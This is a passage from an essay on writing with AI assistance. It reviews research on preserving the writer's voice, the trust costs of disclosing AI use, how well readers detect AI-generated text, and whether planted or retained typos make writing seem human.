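Writers can get help from a model without having it write or change their text. In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who had the model generate much of the text wrote essays that were more likely to take no side. They felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with them as people who had no model. Those who mostly used it for information or advice, or didn't use it, wrote essays that resembled the unassisted ones and felt just as much their own. People chose how to use the model, so those who cared most about their voice may have been the ones who asked for advice. But the result fits the attribution experiments, in which rewording caused most of the harm.

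For a draft that matters, this procedure keeps the wording in the writer's hands:

1. **Ask for a list of faults instead of a new text.** Priya could write: "List the spelling and grammar mistakes. For each one, quote my words, give the correction and explain it in a few words. Don't suggest changes of style." A good answer to her draft would have four entries.
2. **Decide on each change separately.** A reason beside each correction helps a writer who isn't sure of the rule, and makes it easier to spot a change of taste presented as a correction. If the model says that a sentence is unclear, the writer can fix it without asking for a replacement.
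3. **Compare the old and new versions for altered claims.** A word processor's comparison tool will mark every difference. The ones to check first are names, numbers, dates, requests, reasons, the word "not", and expressions of doubt such as "I think". It is also worth checking who did what, since "I didn't check the figures" can easily become a sentence in which nobody did anything.

Keleher's *Applying Aider-like Grammar Corrections to a Novel* describes a version of this for a whole book. The model returns each suggestion as a piece of the original text, a reason and a replacement, and Keleher accepts, rejects or edits them one at a time. A small script then inserts the accepted changes into the manuscript, so the model never retypes a page.

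This takes longer than pasting in a finished rewrite, and it isn't worth the trouble for every message. Someone writing in a second language may also need more than a list of errors. They can ask for two or three ways to say one difficult sentence and choose between them, which at least limits the rewriting to where it is needed.

People often assume that models write the programmer Simon Willison's blog, because he writes about them so much. He uses models to proofread what he publishes, but he himself writes anything that expresses opinions or uses "I" (Willison, 2026). In *Prompts I use*, he calls this his "hard line" and keeps a standing set of proofreading instructions for Claude.

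He does let a model update the documentation for his code, or even write the introductory page of a project. But he then edits out any opinions, including harmless-looking statements that something is "designed to help make code easier to maintain". He explains that the model had no access to his reasons for designing it and had "just made up" that one.

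## Deciding whether to tell readers that a model helped

If Priya sends her manager the polished account of the March figures, she still has to decide whether to mention that a model rewrote it. In some experiments readers think much worse of a writer who used AI, in others they notice nothing, and in a few they prefer the AI version. We can resolve most of the conflict between these results by separating four situations.

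| Situation | Did a model help? | What the reader thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Yes | A model helped, because the writer said so |
| Suspected | Yes | A model probably helped, though nobody has said so |
| Unnoticed | Yes | The writer wrote it alone |
| Wrongly suspected | No | A model probably helped |

An experiment that adds an AI label to text tests the effect of disclosure. Its results don't apply to readers who have no idea that a model was involved.

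### The same email with four explanations

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared several of these situations in one experiment. They asked 647 American adults to imagine an email from someone called Alex, who was thanking a friend, applying for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or giving a colleague feedback. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told some readers that Alex had written the message word by word, others that a chatbot had produced all of it and Alex had changed nothing, and others that it could be either. They told the rest nothing, and didn't mention AI until those readers had rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. These are the average ratings, on a scale where 0 is the average for all readers:

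| What readers heard about the email | Rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers rated Alex much higher when they believed Alex had written the email alone than when they believed a chatbot had written all of it (an effect size of 1.69). If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who believed Alex had written it would give the higher rating about 88% of the time. But readers who were told nothing about who wrote the email rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written it. Mentioning that AI might have been used lowered the rating much less (an effect size of 0.51, compared with readers who were told nothing).

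Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and different messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. They found the same pattern, according to *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026). People who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect others of doing so.

Zhu and Molnar describe these impressions as "overly positive", even among readers who had been reminded about AI. From the ratings, they calculated how likely those readers must have thought it that a chatbot had written the email:

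(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19, or 19%

As an estimate of how often a chatbot writes an entire email, 19% could be about right or even too high. Although 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the past two weeks, participants had done so on an average of only 2.25 days out of 14, and many may only have edited something. The readers who were told nothing are better evidence of naivety than the 19% estimate, because they made no allowance for AI.

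### What disclosure costs

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people trusted someone less for admitting to using AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less who disclosed using AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. People who often used AI themselves also trusted others less for disclosing it, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

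*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, traces the loss of trust to three doubts. Readers wonder whether people normally use AI for such work, whether the person put in the effort, and whether the result reflects that person's own judgement. The first doubt should fade as AI becomes routine. The others might not, because Priya's manager could know that everyone uses AI and still wonder whether Priya has thought about her mistake.

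Disclosure also matters more for some kinds of writing than for others. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as a thank-you letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel. Participants rated the author, were told what share of the text, from 0% to 100%, "was generated or edited by AI", saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random.

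Readers rated authors lower as the stated percentage of AI-supplied text rose. Perceived competence fell only a little over half as much as trustworthiness. Authors lost more trust, and seemed less caring, when the text was a letter or email to a particular person than when it was factual. This extra loss did not grow significantly with the percentage. One reader who learned that AI had supplied 10% of an apology doubted its sincerity because the author had used AI "even just a little".

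Many readers didn't mind AI's involvement. Nakano and colleagues sorted 929 explanations by theme, and the most common, with 183, was that AI had given appropriate help. But in 132 explanations, readers complained of mechanical or unnatural style, sometimes when looking at randomly chosen sentences in a text they had already read. Some readers praised the author's sincerity after being told that AI had written none of the text, although a model had written that text too. The label clearly affected how people judged the prose. The study's design may exaggerate the effect, since asking people to rate a text twice and explain any change encourages them to find a reason for one.

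Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found a similar effect on creative writing in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Readers rated the same poem or story 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI had been involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by varying the stories, giving the AI a name and a gender, and having participants read articles about what machines can do, as Dolan (2026) describes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. None of these changes reliably helped, and readers were just as harsh when told that a person had used AI as a tool. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that readers considered the writing less authentic.

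The penalty for a story seems much smaller than the penalty for Alex, though the scales aren't directly comparable. Story readers were judging a text that was the same with or without the label, while readers of Alex's email were judging a person they had just learned had sent a chatbot's words unchanged. Sending unchanged AI text is also the most extreme way to use a model, although Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty for both AI-assisted and wholly AI-written messages in a survey experiment with 547 people.

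Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although PsyPost cautions that the messages were deliberately logical and based on facts. Disclosing a model's help could therefore damage readers' opinion of Priya without making them doubt her argument.

### What suspicion does

Much of the evidence that suspicion alone does damage goes back to two papers from before ChatGPT. In a paper also called *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed participants short profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by people. In the first experiment, participants who believed that AI had written every profile trusted the hosts as much as those who believed that the hosts had, and both groups gave an average rating of 66.64 out of 100. In the second, participants believed that the profiles were a mixture,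 and the more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

Their third experiment gives the best estimate of the harm. They selected 15 profiles that other people had rated as sounding like AI and 15 rated as sounding human. When readers believed that the hosts had written every profile, they trusted the AI-sounding hosts slightly more (71.1 versus 69.3). When readers believed that AI had written some of the profiles, the AI-sounding hosts lost 3 to 5 points relative to the others.

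In the same paper, hosts whose profiles a reader called "definitely human-written" scored 78.3 for trust, compared with 61.7 for "definitely AI-generated". But readers made those judgements themselves, and someone who already distrusts a host may be more likely to call the profile AI-generated. The gap therefore can't show how much of the distrust came from suspecting AI.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) describes an experiment in which 219 pairs of strangers discussed a workplace policy by text. In some pairs, one or both people could use smart replies. Afterwards, participants who thought their partner had used many smart replies found the partner less cooperative and felt less close to them. These guesses were only weakly correlated with the partner's actual use (0.22).

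Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned who could use smart replies, so they could also estimate the effect of actually using them. Using them made people seem more cooperative to their partners, probably because the suggested replies were positive in tone. The random assignment is evidence that this benefit is causal, but the harm from suspicion is only a correlation. People may have suspected their partners of using smart replies because those partners already seemed cold.

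Later work has confirmed part of this. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* offers better evidence than either older paper, because Zhu and Molnar randomly chose which readers to tell that Alex's email might or might not have been written with AI. Those readers thought less of Alex, but were far less harsh than readers who knew AI had been used. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists studies that found lower trust in chats, online dating and email. Khadpe and colleagues found that readers take thanks and apologies as weaker evidence of warmth when the messages are labelled as AI.

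Other studies found no effect. According to the LinkedIn researchers discussed below, Li and Yang (2024) labelled both human-written content and AI-generated misinformation as AI-generated, and readers found neither less accurate or credible. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* reported no significant change in how people judged a message's tone or clarity. Both studies measured opinions of the content, whereas suspicion seems mainly to harm opinions of the writer.

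The Airbnb result also suggests that people distrust AI help only in some settings. They distrusted it when they thought other hosts had written their own profiles. Most people now receive both AI-assisted and unassisted writing, so Priya can't count on the equal treatment that hosts received when readers thought everyone had used AI.

### When nobody notices

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) studied undisclosed AI help. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Gemma3:4b, rewrite six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020, using four different prompts. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts on a five-point scale, without knowing that AI was involved.

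The rewriting did not significantly change average trust (0.016 points, with a likely range of −0.09 to 0.13) or how transparent the posts seemed. Readers trusted posts rewritten by Claude more than those rewritten by Gemma. They also trusted posts more when the prompt had asked the model to add an idea than when it had asked only for refinement. Nobody had checked the added ideas, and readers couldn't tell that the supposed author hadn't thought of them.

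In other blind comparisons, readers prefer the AI version. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises a study in which readers rated AI-generated poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty, and correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a poem only 46.6% of the time. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), readers rated the helpfulness of replies at 0.69 out of 1 when people had written them with full-message suggestions, and 0.57 when people had written them alone.

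People can also recognise AI text and still like it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that ordinary people could tell a model's legal advice from a lawyer's, but favoured the model's. Someone who wants a legal answer may not care who wrote it.

### Who can recognise AI text

Most people are poor at recognising AI-generated text. Dibia cites six experiments whose 4,600 participants identified AI-generated profiles and similar texts 50 to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. But people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy in research Dibia cites, and could point to specific features of the text.

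Frequent users in the Alex experiments were nonetheless no more suspicious than anyone else. The two findings are compatible, because the other group was looking for AI text while the Alex participants were reading an email. Priya's manager may be able to recognise a rewrite but never think to check.

The LinkedIn participants did better than their headline score suggests. Only 49% of their judgements were correct, but "don't know" counted against them, and three-quarters of the posts were rewrites. They identified 43% of the rewritten posts as AI, while wrongly suspecting 22% of the originals. Their suspicions therefore contained some information. How often such suspicions would be right depends on how common AI is, as this calculation for a feed of 1,000 posts shows:

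| Rewritten posts in the feed | Rewritten posts suspected | Human posts suspected | Suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86 | 179 | 32% |
| 500 | 215 | 112 | 66% |
| 800 | 344 | 45 | 88% |

In the first feed, two out of three suspicions fall on people who wrote their posts without a model. In the last feed, nearly nine in ten suspicions are right, but readers still miss more than half of the posts that a model rewrote.

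The same calculation is useful for judging lists of signs of AI writing. A sign is good evidence only if it is much more common in AI text than in human text. Dashes are a popular example. In van Nuenen's collection of personal stories, 72% of the rewrites contained a dash, but so did 26% of the originals. Finding a dash should therefore multiply the odds that a text is AI-written by about 2.8. If one text in five is AI-written, a dash raises the chance from 20% to about 41%.

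Other popular signs of AI text are less reliable. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* reports that people often rely on long-winded language and grammatical errors, which are misleading. Writers also can't reliably remove the signs by telling a model to avoid them. When Joos and colleagues told the models to make a post "not sound like AI", readers identified 44.6% of the results as AI, compared with 38.7% when the prompt was "Refine this post."

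Some signs are much stronger because they are left over from the way the text was made. Dibia studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, and 4.4% of the reviews alleged that AI had written the book. Some reviewers had found ChatGPT's replies left in the text, or an author who didn't seem to exist. If several people independently point to such evidence in the same book, there is good reason to be suspicious. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing. The allegation was most common for books about generative AI, where it appeared in 35% of critical reviews, perhaps because the subject made readers think of it or because more of those books really were AI-generated.

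People who write everything themselves can still find it hard to convince readers that they didn't use AI. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 crisis-counselling chats in which clients suspected that their counsellor was AI. Suspicion was associated with unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies and slow responses, all of which can come from a busy person following a safety script. Most counsellors reassured their clients, but 182 steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, and 52% of those clients kept pressing, ended the conversation or expressed frustration. A direct answer is probably better than changing the subject, although the 52% figure doesn't measure how often reassurance worked.

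### Whether the objection is prejudice

If most readers can't tell AI text from human text, their objection to it might seem to be mere prejudice, and there is some evidence that it is. Raj and colleagues asked some readers to judge a story on objective qualities such as coherence and logic. Those readers also gave a lower rating if they thought AI had written it, although the label could not have made the story less coherent. The participants in Japan who found randomly highlighted sentences mechanical were probably making the same mistake.

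People may also care less about human authorship than they say. In an experiment with 654 participants, Abel labelled a short story as human-written or AI-generated and measured how much money or work people would give to finish reading it. Readers thought less of the story when it was labelled AI-generated, but they spent as long reading it and would give as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

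These results count against the claim that AI text is always worse to read, but they don't refute the claim that its origin matters. A perfectly forged signature looks the same as a real one, but it isn't prejudice for the signature's owner to object, because a signature's value depends on who made it. A better forgery only makes the fraud harder to detect. Abel's readers wanted to know how a stranger's story ended, which is very different from wanting to know whether a friend is sorry.

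In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026), several teachers at government schools in Pakistan gave a similar reason for refusing to let AI mark quizzes, even though the quizzes had answer keys. They expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort, which a correct mark alone would not provide.

Zhu and Molnar's second experiment also suggests the objection can be reasonable. Readers who knew about the chatbot thought the sender had made less mental effort and that the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two beliefs statistically accounted for the whole penalty. The first is almost certainly true of someone who sends a chatbot's message unchanged, and the second is often a fair guess.

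Unlike a forger, who signs without permission, Priya has approved the model's text and takes responsibility for it. Her email is closer to a letter that an assistant has signed for her with a rubber stamp. That is good enough for confirming a meeting, because the recipient only needs to know that she stands by it, but not for a condolence letter if the recipient hoped that she had spent time thinking about the person who died.

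### Whether to tell

Writers lose trust if they say they used a model, but Schilke and Reimann found that they lose more if they keep quiet and somebody else exposes them, for example with an AI detector.

A simple calculation shows why many writers don't say that a model helped. Suppose a writer loses an amount of trust D by disclosing the help and E by being found out, and the chance of being found out is p. Staying silent loses less trust on average whenever p × E < D. If being found out loses twice as much trust as disclosing, a writer who cares only about trust will stay silent unless the chance of being found out is above 50%. For a single email to a stranger, that chance is probably far lower.

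The risk is greater between people who write to each other often. If each message has a 5% chance of revealing that Priya used AI, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 messages will. Tom might then doubt the other 19. The calculation also leaves out Tom's interest in knowing whose words he is reading. Molnar points out that secrecy puts people who don't use AI at a disadvantage, because those who do can seem more articulate without any penalty.

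Researchers have looked for a form of disclosure that avoids the penalty. The most encouraging result for news writing is in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which reports that a one-line disclosure didn't reduce readers' trust, while a detailed one did. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to get the details on request.

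| What readers learned | What happened |
|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote the whole message | The sender's rating fell sharply (Zhu and Molnar) |
| AI wrote a stated percentage | Higher percentages caused larger falls (Nakano and colleagues) |
| AI only proofread, or a person reviewed its output | Trust still fell (Ober) |
| The author used AI as a tool for a story | Readers were as harsh as if AI had written it alone (Dolan) |
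| One line about AI in a news article | Trust did not fall, and readers checked sources more (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*) |
| A detailed note about AI in a news article | Trust fell, and readers checked sources more still (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*) |

The news result may not apply to personal messages, because readers of a news article mostly want to know whether it is accurate. Saying how little the model did may help. In an experiment that Zhu and Molnar describe, people judged an apology less harshly when its author had used AI only for translation or grammar. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when AI had only proofread, so limiting AI to such tasks may reduce the penalty without removing it.

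A writer can decide by asking what the reader would get wrong without being told that a model helped. If a model corrected Priya's apostrophes, leaving that out would mislead her manager very little, and mentioning it could make her manager trust her a little less. If the model supplied a reason, an idea or an expression of regret, her manager would credit her with something she hadn't thought or felt, so she should either say that it came from a model or take it out.

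A useful note also includes what the writer checked. In Farooq and colleagues' interviews, people used a disclosure to judge whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Priya could write, "ChatGPT helped with the wording, but I checked both totals against the March accounts myself." Her manager might still think a little less of her for using it, but would know the figures were safe to send on.

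## Leaving mistakes and rough edges in

Writers who don't use AI have nothing to disclose, but readers may still suspect them of using it. Jenny Campbell, who is deaf and has depended on writing since childhood, once answered a question about mental health on Reddit with about three careful paragraphs. Someone replied that AI had written them. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* found that she had defended herself against such accusations about a dozen times in five months. She has since given up em dashes and started putting mistakes into her comments, which she calls "painful".

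Some readers would welcome mistakes. In *The social contract of writing*, Johanna Larsson promises to "cherish every single one" of an author's typos. She also asks for writing that is "quirky and different", but writing can be both without spelling mistakes.

### Six kinds of imperfection

| Imperfection | Example | What a reader may learn | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "Teh figures" | The writer typed quickly and didn't reread | A brief stumble, or a wrong fact if the slip is in a name or number |
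| Non-standard grammar | "We was waiting" | Where the writer comes from, or that they learned English later | Usually little, though a wrong tense can hide when something happened |
| Odd but chosen word | "A damp sort of meeting" | How the writer saw it | A moment's thought, and an outsider may not get it |
| Digression | A remark about the client's new office | What the writer noticed or had in mind | Time |
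| Visible hesitation | "I think so, but I only saw page one" | How sure the writer is, and why | A few more words |
| Uneven structure | Ten lines on one risk, half a line on the rest | What worries the writer, or where their knowledge runs out | A search for the request |

Readers can learn something about both the writer and the subject from an odd word or an admitted doubt. They can learn only about the writer from a typing error, because nobody chooses to make one.

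Readers often draw unflattering conclusions from errors. Tess van der Zanden and colleagues (2020) showed people dating profiles with and without language errors, and the same profiles seemed less socially and romantically attractive with errors. Readers took typos mainly as a sign of inattention, and errors that suggested the writer didn't know a rule as a sign of lower intelligence. A writer who leaves mistakes in to seem human may therefore also seem careless.

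### From carelessness to care

In the summer of 2003, Ellison, Heino and Gibbs interviewed 34 users of a large dating site by telephone. *Managing Impressions Online* (2006) reported that these daters took misspellings as evidence that someone lacked interest or education. One woman who received badly written emails from a man wondered what else in his life suffered from the same inattention. The daters gave spelling so much weight because they thought people couldn't easily control it. Even in 2003, though, one man wrote his emails in a word processor so that he could check them before sending them.

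By February 2026, Ellison thought opinion had "come full circle". She said a typo may now signal that the writer cares, "because you took the time to write it yourself" (Hindi, 2026, *Does a typo prove you're human?*). She also said there were "no established norms" yet for using AI to write.

Ellison's daters reasoned that correct spelling took effort. With a model it takes almost none, but that doesn't mean incorrect spelling takes effort. A reader who sees care in a typo has to infer that the writer used no model, and then that the writer therefore cared. The second inference is doubtful, since people also write careless emails by hand.

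*The Typo Vibe Shift*, Michael Waters's May 2026 article in The Atlantic, describes some job applicants who added typos to their cover letters on purpose, and celebrities and chief executives who won praise for sounding authentic in messages full of errors. These examples show that some readers see errors as a sign of authenticity, but not how many do.

Waters also found that people have blamed typos on different things at different times. In England from about the 1500s, readers expected printers to introduce mistakes when they set a manuscript in type. Authors included lists of errata in their books, sometimes complaining that the printer had been drunk or absent. Those lists made a book seem more credible because somebody had taken the trouble to find the mistakes. Typewriters later made mistakes look like the result of the writer's own laziness.

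Friends could read a typo warmly long before ChatGPT. Real Life's *Error Messages* described a misspelling in a chat as "sloppy, candid, as is", and imagined the sender laughing too hard to type. The executives' emails also have a less friendly explanation. Business Insider's *Handcrafted emails can show you're not AI* calls typos "the new status symbol", a way to show power, though an applicant does not gain a chief executive's position by copying their typing.

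### Mistakes that the writer corrects

The best experiments on whether typos make someone seem human come from customer service. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) reports five main experiments, two supplementary ones and a pilot, with 3,399 participants in total. In one, 385 people chatted live with "Angela", a scripted program that the researchers introduced as a research agent. For about half of them, the program made and corrected two typos, typing "helo" and then "*help", and soon afterwards "talking" and then "*taking". Participants' answers to four questions, such as how human the agent seemed and whether it ever got tired, gave a humanness score from 1 to 7.

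Here are the averages from that experiment and three others:

| Agent | No typo | Typo left in | Typo corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, live chat | 3.27 | Not tested | 3.99 |
| Real person, live chat | 3.58 | Not tested | 4.31 |
| Program, second live chat | 3.45 | 3.50 | 4.07 |
| Participants watched, agent unidentified | 3.14 | Not tested | 4.97 |
| Participants watched, "human employee" | 3.78 | Not tested | 5.30 |
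| Participants watched, "AI-powered chatbot" | 2.53 | Not tested | 3.25 |

Corrected typos made the agent seem significantly more human every time, but uncorrected typos made no difference. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that correcting a typo makes the agent seem to be following the conversation and to care about the impression it makes. The old errata lists may have impressed readers for a similar reason.

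This suggests that leaving typos in an email doesn't help the writer. The recipient sees only the finished text, so the closest comparison is with the agent's uncorrected typos, which gained it nothing. Writers can leave a correction visible, as in "Thursday, no, sorry, Friday", but few would do that in a letter to an employer.

The experiments also show that typos can mislead people, since participants who chatted with the program thought it more human when it corrected its spelling. Its score of 3.99 was higher than the 3.58 for real people who made no typos, although the two scores come from separate experiments with different conversations. The effects were largest when participants only watched an agent's greeting, perhaps because they had little else to judge by. All the agents were strangers in a service role and their mistakes were harmless typos, so the experiments didn't test whether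 a friend's apology seems more sincere with a typo in it.

### What readers say they prefer

In a survey for Write That Blog, Cynthia Dunlop asked readers of technical blogs whether they would rather read an author's authentic words, even with awkward phrasing and grammar gaffes, or a version polished by a language model. The author's own words were the choice of 98%.

The respondents were anonymous volunteers from social media, and 85% gave the highest possible rating for how much AI involvement in a blog mattered to them. But self-selection would have to be very strong to explain all of the 98% result. If only 80% of all blog readers preferred the author's own words, people with that preference would have to be about 12 times as likely to answer to turn a ratio of four to one into 49 to one. The wording is a bigger problem. The survey called one option "authentic", a flattering word, and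 didn't offer a text that the author or a human editor had corrected. Respondents also compared descriptions of the two texts without reading either.

When people imagine human writing, they may imagine good human writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers rated research summaries as clearer, more concise and more interesting when they believed a person had written them. But one participant judged a text to be human partly because it was "easy to follow". If readers attribute whatever they enjoy to a person, their preference for human text is weak evidence of whether they would enjoy human text that was badly written.

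In the survey, many committed readers say they will forgive awkward English, which should encourage a blogger nervous about publishing it. They were less forgiving of AI help with the language. Only 23% said they would respond differently if they knew the author was a non-native speaker using AI to translate or improve their own thoughts. One respondent, also a non-native speaker, would still rather read a bad translation with the author's voice in it. Another objected to everything sounding like "LinkedIn Business Influencer nonsense" rather than to perfection, and leaving in typos wouldn't fix that.

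BCG's *UK Employers Seek Typos to Spot AI-Written Applications* reports that 69% of 250 British business leaders also prefer job applications with minor mistakes, which reassure them that no AI was involved.

In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) asked 445 recruiters in Flanders to each judge the résumés of three fictional graduates. The résumés had zero, two or five spelling errors, and also varied in details such as hobbies and student jobs. Two errors lowered the probability of an interview by 7.3 percentage points and five lowered it by 18.5, or about 3.7 points per error. Recruiters thought the applicants who made errors were less conscientious and had weaker mental abilities and interpersonal skills, and these impressions explained about half of the penalty.

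The recruiters took part in April 2020, before they had reason to welcome a misspelling as a sign of human writing, and they knew that nobody would be hired. The penalty may be smaller now. But BCG's figure is about what leaders say they like, which is weak evidence that an applicant with two typos will do better than one without. The penalty also varies among applicants. Sterkens and colleagues describe an American experiment in which non-white applicants whose profiles contained eight spelling errors received lower salary offers than white applicants with the same errors.

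Readers who don't suspect AI don't need mistakes to reassure them that a person wrote the text. Dolan reports that when nobody mentioned AI, Zhu and Molnar's readers already credited the sender with a human writer's effort. Readers like these may notice only that a word is wrong. Boland and Queen (2016) describe an experiment in which people judging strangers as possible colleagues thought them less conscientious, intelligent and trustworthy because of written errors.

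### Planted typos

Someone who generates a whole message with AI can still add typos to it. Ben Horwitz, a Harvard student, used Claude to build Sinceerly, a browser extension that puts mistakes into AI-generated emails. Gupta (2026) describes its three modes in *Meet Sinceerly*. "Subtle" removes filler, adds contractions and usually puts a typo in the first sentence. "Human" also makes the tone more conversational. "CEO" produces a very short message in lower case, sometimes with "sent from my iPhone" at the end. Horwitz started the project as a joke about the "AI slop" in his inbox, but it is a working product that charges $4.99 after a few free uses.

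A planted typo is not a costly signal, because it is equally easy for everyone. Suppose that a model wrote half the emails in an inbox, and that 30% of the emails people wrote themselves contain a typo. These figures are illustrative. The value of a typo as evidence then depends on how many of the generated emails contain one too:

| Generated emails with a typo | Chance that a person wrote an email with a typo |
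|---|---|
| 2% | 94% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 50% |

In the last row, the reader can do no better than chance. Even in the first, an email without a typo has a 42% chance of coming from a person, because most people's emails have no typos. A sensible reader would therefore hold very little against a careful writer, so that writer gains little by adding mistakes on purpose.

Older models made mistakes without being prompted to. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), participants found grammatical problems in 19.6% of human-written online profiles and 14.8% of generated ones. With equal numbers of each, a flawed profile had a 57% chance of being human-written. Other participants, asked who had written the profiles, were slightly more likely to say AI when they saw flawed grammar. Their inference was wrong, perhaps because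 people at the time expected machines to write badly.

After ChatGPT, many readers began to see mistakes as a sign of a human author. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 22 of 42 participants treated spelling and grammar errors this way. But *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists grammatical errors among the reasons people give for calling real texts AI-written. Campbell's deliberate mistakes may therefore not convince the people who accuse her.

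In *Contrariwise*, the editor Andy Hollandbeck (2026) argues against planting typos because a user can tell a model to misspell one word in every 2,000, and online fraudsters have long added small mistakes to their emails to look authentic. Readers who trust typos make the fraudsters' work easier. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), recipients of fake text messages often attributed typos and awkward phrases to human error, but they guessed who had written the messages no better than chance.

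Writers who avoid supposed signs of AI have a related problem, because the signs go out of date. The models that van Nuenen tested added dashes to people's stories. 程 (2026) reports in *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了* that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra was using long dashes only an eighth as often as people do. If that is right, Campbell gave up a punctuation mark that would now make her look slightly more human. 程 also objects that people who give up dashes lose a useful way to explain or add to a thought already on the page.

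Adding oddities at random doesn't help either. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How the AI Writing Panic Is Making Us All Worse Writers* mocks writers who drop strange words into ordinary sentences to avoid sounding like AI. A person's quirks are recognisable because they form a pattern, so a handful of arbitrary ones won't sound like anyone in particular.

### Rough edges worth keeping

Some imperfections are worth keeping because an unusual word, a doubt or a stray detail may contain information that the reader needs. This is a better reason than proving that a person wrote the text. The information is useful even to readers who have never thought about AI, and it stays useful when other people copy the style.

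Tom has been to see Helen, who works for the client that received the wrong March figures. This message to Priya is invented, as are the two versions after it:

> Saw Helen today. They dont want the hole report redone, just the March pages, which suprised me. She says she's happy but she said it like a dentist, so I'm not sure she is. They can do the 14th or 15th and I said yes. She hated the chart on page 6, you were right about the colours. Can you get me the new totals by then?

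A model asked to polish it might return this:

> Hi Priya,
>
> I met with Helen today and have some positive news. The client requires revisions only to the March section, and Helen confirmed that she is happy with this approach. They are available on the 14th or 15th, which I have confirmed. She also provided helpful feedback on the chart on page 6, including the colour scheme. Could you please share the updated totals by then?

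Tom could instead fix only what would confuse Priya:

> Saw Helen today. They dont want the hole report redone, just the March pages, which suprised me. She says she's happy but she said it like a dentist, so I'm not sure she is. They can do the 14th or 15th and I said the 15th. She hated the chart on page 6, you were right about the colours. Can you get me the new totals by the 13th?

The polished version corrects three misspellings that Priya would barely have noticed. It doesn't fix the one real problem, because the model can't determine which day Tom agreed to or when he needs the totals. It also removes his doubt about Helen, so Priya would think the client was satisfied. She would know from either of Tom's versions that somebody should ring Helen again.

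Tom could also correct the spelling in a few seconds, and Priya would lose nothing she could use. But if he replaced the line about the dentist with the more conventional "she seemed hesitant", Priya would get a weaker idea of how Helen sounded. A writer can test any rough spot by asking what the reader would no longer know if it were gone.

Specific details also seem to matter to readers looking for signs of a human author. The expert readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) mentioned grammar or punctuation in 24.8% of their explanations and originality in 23.7%, and they associated the names of real products and brands with human authors. Jewish World Review carried the story of Sneha Sharma, who had applied for up to 300 jobs with the help of AI tools without getting an interview. She got further after writing her résumés from scratch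 and including details of her move to the United States, but she also began calling recruiters, so the details may not be the reason. A model can invent details too, but a false one is risky when the reader can check it.

The case for keeping rough edges may seem to romanticise bad writing. Most rough drafts don't contain a detail as memorable as the dentist. They are rough because the writer hasn't decided what to say, and readers have to work it out themselves, however authentic the text is. One of Dunlop's respondents remembered colleagues' machine-translated messages as having "the ghost of sense", which took some effort to tease out.

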